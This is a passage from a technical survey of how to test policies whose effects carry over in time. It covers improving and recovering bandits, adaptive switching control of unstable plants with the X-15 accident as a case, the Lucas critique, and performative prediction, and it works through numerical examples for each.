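Noise makes this much harder because a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the projected total. In Amichay and Mansour's method, $M$ tries in each half leave an error of order $T^2/M^{1.5}$ in that total, while testing $K$ options adds about $KM$ to the regret. Balancing the two gives policy regret of order $K^{3/5}T^{4/5}$, and Amichay and Mansour prove that no method can achieve a lower rate for payoffs that rise linearly. For two options and a million rounds, $M$ is about 48,000 before constants and logarithms, so testing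 takes nearly a fifth of the rounds. They also report that the noisy version of Metelli and colleagues' method loses an amount proportional to $T$ on their hardest examples.

With many options, the searcher may not have time to test them all. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) examines what share of the best option's total a search can secure. Earlier work showed that, for $k$ options with diminishing returns, a method without randomness may get only about $1/k$ of that total, and a randomised one about $1/\sqrt k$. With 100 options, these shares are 1% and 10%, ignoring constants.

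Their method picks an option at random and uses it for as long as its payoff after $n$ uses is at least

$$m\left(\frac{n}{\tau}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $m$ is an estimate of what the best option will eventually pay and $\tau$ is roughly the length of the search. When the payoff falls below this rising standard, the searcher drops the option for good and picks another at random. A smaller $\alpha$ sets a higher standard early on. If the best option makes enough of its progress early, this raises the guaranteed share, for instance to about a fifth with 100 options and $\alpha$ close to 1/2.

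But a high standard can eliminate options that pay little at first. With $\alpha=1$, the rising option in the example always meets the standard. With $\alpha=1/2$, the searcher drops it after one use, because it pays 0.01 and the standard is already 0.03. Blum and colleagues suggest choosing $\alpha$ from complete records of similar past searches, such as the learning curves of machine-learning models trained in earlier months.

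### Options that recover with rest

Some options wear out with use but recover when left alone. *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge* (Palma Foster and Tardos, 2026) studies a router that sends data packets to servers, each of which holds one packet at a time and rejects new ones while busy. If the router last tried a server $d$ rounds ago, the server accepts a packet with probability $1-(1-\mu)^d$, where $\mu$ is its chance of finishing a packet in each round.

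With two servers and $\mu=0.5$, always using the same server gets half the packets accepted. Alternating gives each server two rounds to finish and gets three-quarters accepted, the most any policy can achieve. Choosing at random gets two-thirds accepted.

Ordinary bandit methods do surprisingly well in this setting, although they take no account of recovery. If a method keeps ordinary regret small, its long-run acceptance rate is at least

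$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho},\qquad \rho=\sum_j\frac{\mu_j}{1-\mu_j}.$$

For the two servers, $\rho=2$ and the rate is two-thirds. Palma Foster and Tardos proved that such a method achieves at least 77% of the best possible rate for any number of servers at any speeds. In their simulations, EXP3 came close to the guaranteed rate, so the guarantee is not overly cautious.

A neglected server becomes more likely to accept the next packet, which draws the searcher back to it. When the searcher neglected the rising option, which improves with use, its payoff stayed low, so dropping it seemed right. A searcher limited to an ordinary bandit method is therefore much safer with options that recover than with options that need practice.

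Planning for recovery can capture most of the remaining 23%. Palma Foster and Tardos credit Kleinberg and Immorlica with a method that nearly matches the best possible schedule whenever resting an option raises its payoff by smaller and smaller amounts. Other models, called blocking bandits, forbid using the same option twice in a row.

### Payoffs that depend on recent use

In a tallying bandit, an option's payoff depends on how many times the searcher has used it in the last $m$ rounds, including the current one. The payoff can rise or fall with this count in any way. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* gives an example with two options and $m=2$. Restated in terms of payoffs, each option has a payoff of 1 if its count is one and 0 if its count is two. Staying with either option yields 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while alternating yields 1 every round.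 The searcher therefore has to measure policy regret against the best sequence of choices rather than the best single option.

Without noise, the searcher can measure each option's reward at each count from 1 to $m$ and then plan the best sequence. With $K=10$ options and $m=5$, there are only 50 rewards to measure, compared with 100,000 possible sequences of five choices. Policy regret against the best sequence is at most $(m+1)K$, which is 60 in this example.

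When payoffs are noisy, the paper's method considers every schedule that repeats after $\sqrt T$ rounds, because one of these is always nearly optimal. It runs a few of them, discards the early repetitions in each run to remove carry-over, and uses the rest to estimate the payoff at each count. It can then score all the schedules from these estimates and drop the poor ones without running them. Its regret grows as $mK\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms, and no method can do better than $\sqrt{mKT}$.

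This result is more theoretical than practical. The searcher has to know $m$, or at least an upper limit on it, and there are far too many schedules to list. The constants are also so large that, with ten options, $m=5$ and 95% confidence, the bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after about a trillion rounds. A searcher with three or four options would do better to measure the payoffs at each count directly and plan from the averages.

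### When using one option changes another

The models so far assume that using an option changes only that option's payoff. *Influential Bandits* (Sato and Ito, 2025) lets it change the payoffs of other options too. Its example is a viewer who tires of horror films but enjoys them again after a comedy. In the model, each use of option $i$ permanently adds a fixed amount $A_{ij}$ to the loss from option $j$.

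A standard confidence-bound method can fail here even without noise. In one example, both options start with a loss of 1. Each use of the first raises both losses by 1, while each use of the second raises the first option's loss by 1 and its own by 2. The best plan is to use only the first. But as the first option's measured loss rises, the method still has an old, lower figure for the second, so it keeps returning to the second. The increases in loss from each return are permanent, and total regret grows almost as fast as $T^2$.

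The repaired method assumes that an option's loss may have fallen by as much as 1 in each round since its last use, and picks the option with the lowest loss on that assumption. Every option therefore gets another trial before its record is too far out of date, and regret grows only as $KT\log T$. No method can guarantee less than linear growth, since even the first choice may raise every later loss.

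The guarantee depends on the restrictive assumption that two options affect each other equally. Horror films would have to change the appeal of comedies by the same amount as comedies change the appeal of horror films. A searcher can test this by using each option several times in separate units and measuring how much the other changes. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024) instead uses a network to specify which options change when the searcher uses a given one. It covers payoffs that only rise or only fall, so it would not cover the viewer who recovers from horror films by watching a comedy.

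## Switching controllers on a running machine or plant

Engineers call the system they steer a plant, whether it is a chemical works, a motor or an aircraft, and they call the policy that steers it a controller. Testing a controller changes the plant's state, such as its temperature or speed, but usually not the rules the plant obeys. A bad controller can drive the state far from its target, and the next controller has to start from there.

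The simplest plant with this problem has one variable:

$$x'=ax+qu.$$

Here $x$ is the deviation from the target, such as how many degrees too hot a reactor is, and $x'$ is the rate at which it changes. The controller chooses the input $u$. If $a$ is positive, the deviation grows faster as it gets larger, as in a reaction that speeds up as it gets hotter. The sign of $q$ determines whether a positive input raises or lowers $x$. The searcher knows neither $a$ nor the sign of $q$.

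Feedback makes the input depend on the measured state. The simplest rule is $u=kx$, where $k$ is the gain, which gives $x'=(a+qk)x$. If $a+qk$ is negative, the plant is stable, and the deviation shrinks to zero from any starting value. If it is positive, the deviation grows exponentially.

Suppose $a=1$, $q$ is either 1 or −1, and the searcher tries the gains 2 and −2. One gain makes the deviation shrink at rate 1 and the other makes it grow at rate 3. If the wrong gain runs for five units of time, a deviation of 1 grows to 3.3 million. If the right gain then runs for five units, the deviation falls to about 22,000. The total squared deviation is three times as large during the right gain's trial as during the wrong one's, so a searcher who compares the totals picks the wrong gain. Longer trials are the usual remedy for carry-over, but here they give the wrong gain more time to increase the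 deviation.

### Searching until something works

Mårtensson (1985), in *Adaptive Stabilization of General, Multivariable, Continuous- or Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, proved that a searcher can stabilise an unknown linear plant with very little prior knowledge. The plant may have any number of variables, inputs and outputs. The searcher only needs to know the order of some controller that would stabilise it, meaning how many variables that controller keeps in memory. The rule $u=kx$ has order zero. The search works as follows:

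1. Lay out a path through all controllers of that order which comes arbitrarily close to every one of them, again and again. For the one-variable plant, the gain swings between positive and negative values over an ever wider range.
2. Keep a running total of the squared inputs and outputs. This total can never fall.
3. Let the total determine the position on the path, in such a way that the search moves more and more slowly as the total grows.

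Controllers very close to a stabilising one also stabilise the plant, so the path keeps passing through stretches of stabilising controllers. During such a stretch the state shrinks, which limits how much more the total can grow. Because the search has slowed down, that growth eventually becomes too small to move the search out of the stretch. The controller then settles and the state goes to zero.

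If the order is unknown, the search can also go through the possible orders, returning to each for longer and longer stretches. Mårtensson (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization Without High-Gain*, describes knowing the order as both necessary and sufficient, but the earlier paper limits the necessity to controllers with a fixed structure.

Mårtensson meant the result only as a proof of what is possible. He called the controller "absolutely useless for every practical purpose".

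### The cost of an exhaustive search, and a remedy

Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, simulated a search of this kind on the one-variable plant with $a=1$ and $q=-1$. The output started at 1 and peaked at about 300,000 before coming back down. The slowing that lets the search settle also explains the peak, because during a bad stretch the search moves on only if the running total grows a great deal, which requires a very large state.

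The simulated plant recovered because its input had no limit. If a real input could not exceed 1 in size, then once $x$ passed 1, $x'=x-u$ would be positive whatever the controller did, and the plant would be in a trap.

Measurement noise is another problem. Fu and Barmish tested a related scheme in which the running total $z$ grows at the rate $y^2$, where $y$ is the measured state, and the gain is $z^2\cos z$. They added a measurement error that oscillated with an amplitude of 0.25. Even with the plant at rest, this error adds about 0.03 to $z$ per unit of time. $z$ therefore keeps growing, the gain swings more and more widely, and the plant becomes unstable.

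Their remedy is to try a short list of controllers and abandon each one as soon as it fails a test:

1. Make a finite list of controllers such that, for every plant the searcher considers possible, at least one of them stabilises it.
2. Connect the first controller and wait for $2\tau$, where $\tau$ is a period set in advance for each controller.
3. Monitor the total squared output over the latest period,
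$$V(t)=\int_{t-\tau}^{t}y(s)^2\,ds.$$
4. Keep the controller as long as $V(t)\le\mu V(t-\tau)$, where $\mu$ is a number below 1, also set in advance for each controller. When the test fails, connect the next controller on the list.

The searcher chooses $\tau$ and $\mu$ so that a controller always passes on the plants it is meant for. Without noise, the search therefore never drops the right controller, and it goes through the list at most once.

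If the searcher can measure the whole state, the waiting time can be as short as desired. For the one-variable plant, Fu and Barmish used the gains 2 and −2 and a waiting time of 0.5. Their rule requires $x^2$ to fall to 61% or less of its value half a time unit earlier. The right gain reduces it to 37%, while the wrong one multiplies it by 20. If the wrong gain comes first, a deviation of 1 grows to about 4.5 before the switch, compared with 300,000 in the exhaustive search.

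Noise can make every controller fail the test when the output is small. The modified rule therefore returns to the start of the list after the last controller fails. The state then settles in a region around zero whose size is proportional to the noise.

The method assumes an upper limit on the plant's order and a closed, bounded set of possible plants. This excludes a plant such as $\varepsilon x'=x+u$ if $\varepsilon$ could be any positive number, however small, because $x$ could then grow arbitrarily fast and no fixed waiting time would be short enough.

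The state can still grow a lot during the search. The guarantee limits its square to a constant times the square's initial value, but this constant is the product of one factor for each controller on the list. With five controllers and a factor of 20 for each, the constant is 3.2 million. Waiting times add up too. In Fu and Barmish's example of a second-order plant with one unknown number, the list has five controllers, and the search takes at least 13.4 units of time to reach the fifth. They also warn that constructing the list may take too much computation.

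### Switching on evidence

Morse (1995), in *Control Using Logic-Based Switching*, splits the search into deciding when to switch and deciding which controller to use next. Trying controllers in a fixed order settles the second decision in advance, which makes it a poor choice for a long list of controllers.

Morse describes a fixed-order rule that needs no decay rates. It measures the total squared error over a controller's first short period, then switches when the total since that controller took over exceeds $n$ times that amount, where $n$ is the number of controllers tried so far, counting repeats. The rule becomes more tolerant with every switch. It may drop a good controller early, so it has to return to every controller. With $n=1$, any further error leads to a switch. In the one-variable example, if the right gain comes first, the rule drops it after one period, tries the wrong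 gain, and keeps the right one the second time.

A supervisor can choose more directly by using a model of each possible plant. It predicts the output with each model, adds up the squared prediction errors, and connects the controller designed for the model with the smallest total. In the example, suppose $x=1$ and the searcher applies $u=2$. The model with $q=1$ predicts that $x$ will rise at rate 3, and the model with $q=-1$ predicts that it will fall at rate 1. A brief rise is enough to identify the plant, so the supervisor can find the right controller from data produced by a wrong one.

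Changing controllers too often is dangerous even if each one works well alone. Suppose the state consists of two deviations, $(p,r)$. In one step, the first controller changes the state to $(2r,0)$, and the second changes it to $(0,2p)$. Either controller alone brings both deviations to zero within two steps. But if the searcher alternates them from $(0,1)$, starting with the first, the states are $(2,0)$, $(0,4)$, $(8,0)$ and so on, with the nonzero deviation doubling at each step.

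Two common rules prevent rapid switching. Hysteresis switching changes controllers only when a rival's total error is lower by a fixed margin. Dwell-time switching holds each controller for a minimum time before it compares the totals again. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, give a formula for that minimum. If the state under each controller is at most $\kappa\rho^s$ times its starting size after $s$ steps, apart from the effect of disturbances, the dwell time must exceed

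$$\frac{\log\kappa}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

With $\kappa=5$ and $\rho=0.8$, this is 7.2, so each controller should run for at least eight steps. After eight steps, the state is at most 84% of its size at the last switch, plus the effect of disturbances.

Morse's simplest proofs assume that one of the models matches the plant exactly. They also use error totals that never fall, so noise makes them grow without limit. Giving older errors less weight avoids this, but then switching may never stop and the analysis becomes much harder.

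Switching can be safer if the searcher knows the plant and only needs to keep its state within limits. Each controller has a set of starting states from which it never breaks those limits, and slow, cautious controllers have larger sets than fast ones. The supervisor Morse describes starts with a cautious controller and switches to a faster one once the state enters the faster one's set.

### Scoring controllers from recorded data

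A supervisor that relies on models can choose the wrong controller if none of its models is close to the real plant. Wang and Safonov (2005), in *Stability of Unfalsified Adaptive Control Using Multiple Controllers*, report simulations in which such a supervisor discarded a stabilising controller and settled on a destabilising one. Their alternative, unfalsified control, uses no model of the plant. It scores every controller, including those it has never connected, on the recorded inputs and outputs.

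Suppose each controller compares the output $y$ with a target $r$ and applies $u=C(r-y)$. For each controller, the searcher works out the target that would have led it to produce the recorded inputs:

$$\tilde r=\frac{u}{C}+y.$$

This is the controller's fictitious reference signal. If a modest target would have led to large inputs or large errors, the controller gets a poor score. A typical score is the highest value so far of

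$$\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert\tilde r-y\rVert^2}{\lVert\tilde r\rVert^2+\alpha},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the total of the squares since the start and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A lower score is better, and the supervisor switches when a rival's score is lower than the current controller's by a set margin.

Wang and Safonov proved that switching stops and the system is stable whenever the list is finite and contains at least one stabilising controller. They assumed nothing about the plant, although their analysis leaves out noise, disturbances and any initial deviation. The controllers must allow the searcher to calculate $\tilde r$ without the calculation itself becoming unstable.

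The main objection is that the method can connect a destabilising controller on the way. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, demonstrated this on the plant $x'=x+u$ with the controllers $C=2$ and $C=0.5$. The first stabilises the plant and the second doesn't. Suppose the input is 2 at a moment when the output is 1. The fictitious targets are 2 and 5. Leaving out $\alpha$, the scores are

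$$\frac{2^2+1^2}{2^2}=1.25\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{2^2+4^2}{5^2}=0.8,$$

so the destabilising controller looks better.

In their simulations, the stabilising controller ran first and the supervisor could switch every five seconds. It connected the destabilising controller every time:

| Initial state | Seconds with the destabilising controller | Largest input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 645 |
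| 10 | 20 | 7,483 |
| 120 | 35 | 1,228,000 |

Each controller's score is its worst ratio so far, which probably explains why the destabilising controller stayed in use longer when the initial deviation was larger. A large initial deviation gives the first controller a bad score that never improves, so the destabilising controller stays in use until its own score is even worse. With an initial state of 0, allowing switches every 0.1 seconds reduced the time with the destabilising controller to 2.5 seconds but increased the number of switches from two to six.

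While a stabilising controller is running, the recorded inputs and outputs stay bounded, and Dehghani and colleagues show that the scores of the other controllers then stay bounded too. An untried controller's score may therefore not show that the controller is unstable until someone connects it.

The theorem guarantees eventual stability, and the supervisor did return to the stabilising controller in these runs. Dehghani and colleagues concede that other methods may do no better if they assume nothing about the plant. But they argue that an engineer who is sure the list contains a stabilising controller must already know something about the plant, and they recommend using that knowledge. They also found a way to implement controllers without Wang and Safonov's restriction on them.

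If a controller's score can never improve, an old failure can keep it out of use even after a change in the plant has made it suitable. In *Model-Free Adaptive Switching Control of Time-Varying Plants*, Battistelli, Hespanha and colleagues (2013) let the supervisor erase its records only when the plant's measured performance is not much worse than expected from the current controller's score. They proved stability for plants that change slowly or rarely, provided that at every moment at least one controller on the list suits the plant.

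### How much ignorance costs

Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, calculated how much any method must lose if it starts with an unknown plant, has no stabilising controller and can't reset. Their plants follow

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

where $x_t$ is now a list of $d$ numbers, $A$ and $B$ are unknown tables of coefficients and $w_t$ is a disturbance. For every method, there is a plant on which it almost certainly loses an amount that grows exponentially with $d$.

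The proof uses an $A$ with random entries and no disturbances. Each step reveals how $A$ acts in at most two new directions, those of the current state and the current input, so most directions are still unexplored after $d/8$ steps. The next state therefore has a part that nobody could have predicted and cancelled, and the square of this part almost certainly at least doubles at every step. Over the $d/8$ steps, the sum of squared states and inputs is at least $2^{d/8-1}$. With 400 variables, this lower bound is about 560 trillion after 50 steps. Someone who knew $A$ could have brought the plant to rest in one step, with a sum of about 41.

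Chen and Hazan also give a method whose loss is not much greater than this minimum. It sends a pulse through each input in turn, large enough to drown out the disturbances, and estimates $A$ and $B$ from the response. It then calculates a stabilising controller, lets the state settle and starts to optimise. The exponential loss occurs only once, and after that regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ or more slowly. However, the pulses are exponentially large and would destroy most machines. Chen and Hazan left open whether a method could achieve the same regret with smaller inputs.

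The plants in the proof are unstable in almost every direction, but many real plants have only a few unstable directions. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) learns to control only those few. The number of samples grows as $\ell^2 d_u$, where $\ell$ is the number of unstable directions and $d_u$ the number of inputs. With three unstable directions and two inputs, $\ell^2 d_u$ is 18, before constants, whether the plant has ten variables or a thousand. *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025) takes a similar approach to plants whose state the searcher can only partly observe. The approach requires that a single controller could stabilise the plant whatever its stable part turned out to be.

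When the searcher has a list of controllers, the loss depends on how many of them are bad. Li, Preiss and colleagues showed in *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* (2023) that EXP3 fails here even with mini-batching. An unstable controller that starts from a small state may do little harm within its mini-batch, so EXP3 keeps using it. When the state is already large, even a good controller gets a bad score.

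They added a test at every step. If a controller takes over when the state is $x_0$, then $s$ steps later the state must satisfy

$$\lVert x_s\rVert\le\kappa\rho^s\lVert x_0\rVert+\beta w,$$

where $w$ is the largest possible disturbance and $\kappa$, $\rho$ and $\beta$ describe how a good controller behaves. With $\kappa=2$, $\rho=0.9$ and $\beta w=0.5$, a state of size 10 may be at most 12.3 after five steps and 2.9 after twenty. The searcher drops a controller for good the first time it fails. If every controller fails, the searcher relaxes the limits and starts again.

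With $N$ controllers, of which $M$ lack the required stability, policy regret is at most of order

$$N^{1/3}T^{2/3}+e^{O(M)}.$$

The first part is the usual loss from carry-over. The second is the one-time loss from trying the bad controllers, which may run one after another, each starting from the state the last one left. If each multiplies the state by ten before it fails the test, three in a row multiply it by a thousand.

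Li and colleagues compared the new method with two others on a simulated drone with 81 candidate controllers. EXP3 with blocks produced large spikes in the drone's path. A rule that settles on the first controller to pass a stability test did better at first because it hardly explored, but it usually settled on a mediocre controller, and the new method overtook it. If a crash ended the flight, the rule's early lead would matter more than the new method's later gains.

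Kim and Lavaei (2024), in *Online Bandit Nonlinear Control with Dynamic Batch Length and Adaptive Learning Rate*, relax the requirement that a good controller shrink the state exponentially. Weaker stability can take much longer to confirm, so their method varies the block length.

A searcher that knows how the plant responds avoids most of these problems. Nakamura and colleagues assume this knowledge, and also that every candidate stabilises the plant. The unknowns are the disturbances and the changing costs, such as electricity prices. After each step, the searcher subtracts the predicted state from the observed one to get the disturbance, then calculates what every candidate would have done under the same disturbances since the start.

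These calculated scores have no carry-over, because every candidate runs through its own simulated history. Only the real plant has to switch controllers, and a minimum dwell time keeps its state bounded. Regret grows as $\sqrt{T\log N}$. For ten controllers and a million steps, this is about 1,500 ignoring constants, compared with 21,500 for the first part of the bound above. The method requires disturbances that don't depend on the controller's actions, so it wouldn't suit a plant whose operators react to the controller.

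### Acting on an estimate

Many adaptive controllers keep estimating the plant's coefficients and adjust their gains as if the latest estimate were correct, rather than switching between fixed candidates. Morse's model-based supervisors also use this principle, called certainty equivalence. It works well if ordinary operation provides enough information to correct the estimates, but it doesn't make the controller choose actions that would provide more.

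Take the plant $x_{t+1}=2x_t+qu_t$, where $q$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so its mean is 0. A controller that treats this mean as the true value of $q$ applies no input, because input would have no effect if $q$ were 0. Starting from 1, the state grows to 2, 4 and 8, and the controller never gets any data about the sign of $q$.

Around 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum argued that an input both steers the plant and reveals how it behaves. He called control that weighs both effects dual control. In the example, an input of −0.1 takes the state from 1 to 1.9 or 2.1, which reveals the sign of $q$, and the next input can bring the state to zero. If random disturbances of up to 0.5 affect each step, this probe is too small to reveal the sign reliably. An input of −1 is large enough, because without the disturbance the next state would be 1 or 3, but it risks a larger deviation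 from zero. Calculating the best compromise exactly is impractical for all but small problems, because the controller has to plan for everything it might learn later.

Certainty equivalence can also fail because the model is too simple for any estimate to be right. Charles Rohrs and co-authors gave the best-known example in the 1980s. Their adaptive controllers were designed for the plant $x'=-x+2u$, which is stable under $u=-kx$ for every positive gain $k$. The model left out a response about fifteen times as fast as the main one, and with it the real plant becomes unstable once $k$ exceeds about 17.

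A constant disturbance was enough to destabilize a plant that had been stable without a controller. The controllers couldn't remove the resulting error, so they kept raising the gain. A search over fixed controllers can have the same problem if the designer overlooks part of the plant, but a short list of controllers at least limits how high the gain can go.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket plane for research at very high speed and altitude. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive flight control system. That aircraft crashed on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. NASA's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* calls this the only fatal flight accident of an aerospace vehicle with such a system.

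According to NASA's short history, an electrical disturbance made the aircraft harder to control during the climb. After the aircraft peaked at 266,000 feet, its slow drift off heading became a spin. Adams recovered from the spin into an upside-down dive at 4.7 times the speed of sound. As the aircraft fell into thicker air, the adaptive system made it pitch up and down, and the growing oscillations led to its break-up.

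The adaptive system's gain was too high for the dive. A controller needs a high gain in thin air because control surfaces have little effect there. In thicker air the same movement has much more effect, so the gain has to come down quickly. In Rohrs's plant, the highest safe gain would similarly fall from 17 to 1.7 if the input became ten times as effective. An adaptive method that assumes a fixed or slowly changing plant may not keep up with such a change.

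The adaptive system was not the only cause of the accident. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a later engineering analysis, concentrates on the electrical system. The spin also began before the final oscillations. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a detailed simulation that included the original controller, and designed a replacement with a proof of stability. The proof applies to the aircraft as modelled, so it does not guarantee stability if the real aircraft has a fast response or a fault that the model leaves out.

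## Testing policies on people and programs that respond

Customers, drivers and taxpayers change their behaviour when a policy changes, and so do programs that learn, whereas a reactor obeys the same physical laws even if a bad controller overheats it. The data a searcher uses to choose a policy for people or learning programs therefore depend on which policy was in force when the data came in.

### The Lucas critique

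In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that this undermines the usual way of comparing economic policies. Economists described the economy with an equation such as

$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,\,x_t,\,\theta,\,\varepsilon_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ the policy and other outside influences, $\theta$ a set of fixed numbers and $\varepsilon_t$ random noise. They estimated $\theta$ from past data, put different future policies into the equation and compared the simulated results.

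Lucas pointed out that $\theta$ summarises people's decisions, such as how much of their income they spend. Those decisions depend on what people expect, which depends on the rule the government follows. If $\lambda$ describes that rule, then $\theta$ is a function $\theta(\lambda)$ that changes when the rule does. Even a perfect estimate of $\theta$ made under the old rule would be wrong under a new one.

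One of his examples is the link between inflation and output. In a simplified version, output rises half a percent above its trend for each percentage point of inflation above what people expect. While inflation averages 2%, a year of 4% inflation brings output 1% above trend, and an economist will find a stable relationship in the data. If the government then makes 4% the norm, people come to expect it and output returns to trend.

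Another example bears directly on trials. A tax credit for investment has a larger immediate effect if firms think it will soon end, because they bring forward purchases they would have made later. Let $q$ be the chance that a credit now off will be on next year, and $p$ the chance that a credit now on will stay on. In Lucas's model, the response when the credit comes on, relative to the response to a permanent credit, is

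$$\frac{1+r+(q-p)(1-\delta)}{r+\delta},$$

where $r$ is the cost of capital and $\delta$ the rate at which equipment wears out. With his figures of 14% and 15%, the results are:

| What firms expect | $q$ | $p$ | Relative response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent credit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One year of credit, never repeated | 0 | 0 | 3.9 |
| One year on, then five years off on average | 0.2 | 0 | 4.5 |
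| Credit on in alternate years | 1 | 0 | 6.9 |

The second row describes a one-year trial that firms know is a trial, which would overstate the effect of a permanent credit almost fourfold. In the model, firms can adjust fully within a year, so the real ratios are probably smaller, but the direction of the error is clear.

Lucas concluded that economists can evaluate only policies that follow a stable rule people understand. This is a problem for switchback experiments, because keeping the schedule secret stops people from reacting before a switch but also stops them from responding to the policy as they would in steady use.

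He did not object to short-term forecasts. Forecasters kept correcting their equations for the latest errors, and this worked well for the next few quarters. But they could not use this method to tell which policy was best in the long run.

### Refitting to the latest data

Many firms handle change as those forecasters did, by refitting. They repeatedly choose the policy that would have done best on the latest data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when refitting converges on a stable policy. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

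A pricing example shows where refitting leads. A firm with no costs sells $A-p$ units at price $p$, so its profit is $p(A-p)$. For a fixed $A$, the best price is $A/2$. But some customers look for alternatives when the price is high, and $A$ settles at $12-0.5p$. Suppose the firm starts at a price of 6 and refits each time $A$ has settled:

| Stage | Price | $A$ once customers respond | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
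| Start | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| First refit | 4.5 | 9.75 | 23.63 |
| Second refit | 4.875 | 9.56 | 22.85 |
| Third refit | 4.78 | 9.61 | 23.08 |
| Where refitting settles | 4.8 | 9.6 | 23.04 |
| Best price | 4 | 10 | 24 |

The firm sees no reason to change its price from 4.8. It estimates from its data that $A$ is 9.6, so it expects a price of 4 to earn only $4\times5.6=22.4$. But a price of 4 would bring customers back, raise $A$ to 10 and earn 24.

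Perdomo and colleagues call a policy like the price of 4.8 performatively stable, because it is the best choice for the data it produces. The performatively optimal policy, here a price of 4, does best once its own effect on the data is included. In their notation, a policy with settings $\theta$ produces data $z$ from a distribution $D(\theta)$ and has loss $\ell(z;\theta)$. A stable policy $\theta_S$ and an optimal policy $\theta_O$ satisfy

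$$\theta_S=\arg\min_\theta\,\mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta),\qquad \theta_O=\arg\min_\theta\,\mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

This difference corresponds to the one between ordinary and policy regret. A firm that always charges 4.8 has no ordinary regret, but its policy regret is 0.96 per period. Similarly, a player who always defects against Tit-for-Tat has no ordinary regret but earns a low total payoff.

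### When refitting converges

Refitting converges to a unique stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the settings, $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ is the most the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data or the settings. Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the pricing example, the loss is minus the profit. Its curvature is 2, and its slope changes by 1 per unit of $A$. If $\beta$ counts only the change with $A$, the factor is $0.5\times1/2=1/4$, so four refits bring the price from 6 to within 0.01 of 4.8.

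If $A$ instead settles at $12-sp$, a larger $s$ means a stronger response:

| $s$ | Stable price | Best price | Stable profit as a share of the best | Effect of refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 100% | settles at once |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 4 | 96% | error shrinks to a quarter each time |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 89% | error halves each time |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 75% | price swings back and forth for ever |
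| 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 64% | error grows by half each time |

Refitting therefore works best when the data respond only weakly to the setting, which is when it is least needed. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal settings differ by at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For $s=0.5$ and prices up to 6, this limit is 3 and the actual gap is 0.8.

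Smaller steps can help when the response is strong. With $s=3$, a firm that moves only a fifth of the way to the price it calculates from its data halves its distance from the stable point each time. It still ends up at 2.4 instead of 1.5, because taking smaller steps doesn't move the stable point.

If the loss function has too little curvature, even a very weak response can prevent repeated refitting from converging. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the loss is proportional to $y\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome $y$ is a small positive multiple of $\theta$. The loss is lowest at $\theta = -1$ when $y$ is positive and at $\theta = 1$ when $y$ is negative, so refitting alternates between −1 and 1 forever. A firm that can choose only between a high fare and a low one may have the same problem.

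If responses are abrupt, there may be no stable policy. Suppose an outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Every forecast then leads to an outcome that a different forecast would have predicted better. A random mixture of forecasts can still be stable. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number just below it, the outcomes are half 0s and half 1s, and no single forecast does noticeably better on those data.

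*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this idea to data that can depend in any way on the whole history of policies. It calls a sequence of policies stable if no fixed policy would have had a lower loss on the data that appeared. This is the same condition as having no ordinary regret, so a stable sequence can still be far from the best.

### Looking for the best point

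To find the best policy, the searcher has to measure how the data respond. The simplest way is to run two policies close to the present one and wait for the response to each. A firm now charging 4.8 that tries both 4.7 and 4.9 earns 23.27 at the lower price and 22.79 at the higher one once $A$ has settled, so it should lower the price. But the two profits differ by only 0.48, which noise could easily hide. Moving downhill on the performative loss can also lead to a poor local optimum, because that loss may have several local optima even when the ordinary loss has only one.

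Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, get more out of each trial. A bandit method would record only the profit. Their searcher also sees the data behind it and knows how to score any other policy on those data. The remaining uncertainty is how far the data would shift under that other policy. If $\theta$ is a policy already tried and $\theta'$ an untried one, the true loss of $\theta'$ differs from its loss on the data from $\theta$ by at most

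$$L\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

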